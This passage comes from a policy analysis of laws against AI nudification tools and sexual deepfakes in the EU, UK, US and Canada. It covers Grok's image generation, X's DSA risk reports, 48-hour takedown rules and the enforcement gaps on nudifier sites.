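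But the ban may not cover much of what users did in January. An ordinary bikini covers a person's intimate parts, and wearing one is not a sexually explicit activity. Transparent clothing is harder to classify. The Verge's 2025 test video of Taylor Swift undressing fits the definition far better than most of the bikini edits.

Canadian lawmakers dealt with this gap more directly in the spring, when they amended a criminal law bill to include "nearly nude" images. They voted down a proposal to add images of people in transparent swimwear or covered in blood or bruises.

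The same EU package set December 2 as the deadline for older AI systems to mark their images, video and audio in a way that software can detect. These marks can help platforms recognize fakes but don't prevent people from making them.

### Rules in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have focused more on getting images removed. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues note in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) that new rules in both countries require platforms to remove nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours. The US requirement, part of the Take It Down Act, took effect in May. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned that companies had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

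A 48-hour removal deadline would have helped victims such as Maddie, who reported images to X and never heard back. It is less effective against a tool that publishes pictures instantly, because thousands of people can see and copy a picture before the deadline passes. It also does nothing about images that stay in the standalone app.

### Whether Europe needed a new law

Suzanne Vergnolle doubts that the EU should add prohibitions when it has not enforced its existing ones. X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none mentioned Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports.

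The omission is most serious in any report X wrote after August 2024, when Grok began making images. X then had a chatbot on its network that could create the material its reports were supposed to consider.

Vergnolle also found that X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting children's access. One report rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that a platform can't leave an integrated service out of its assessment.

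She overstates the evidence once, by treating the estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children as a minimum count of CSAM, but her argument about the risk reports does not depend on that claim.

Shultz and colleagues argue for a specific ban. They say the EU's older rules work only after the harm is done, rely on victims to find and report the images, and place their strictest duties on the largest platforms, while most deepfake pornography is on small sites that are often based abroad.

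They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50, including about one in six of the women, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Others appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait, or only in old search results.

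Both arguments are persuasive, but they apply to different services. For pictures that @Grok posted on X, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already required X to consider the danger in advance, and a new ban can't make up for slow enforcement. The DSA offered much less protection against the standalone app, the API and small nudification sites, so a rule aimed at whoever supplies the tool was a meaningful addition to the law.

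The ban will also need enforcement. On the day it took effect, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. Millions of people in the EU visit these sites, and outsiders can't verify what safeguards they have. SpaceXSI should be easier to hold to the rules, since regulators know who runs it and it has a large business to protect.
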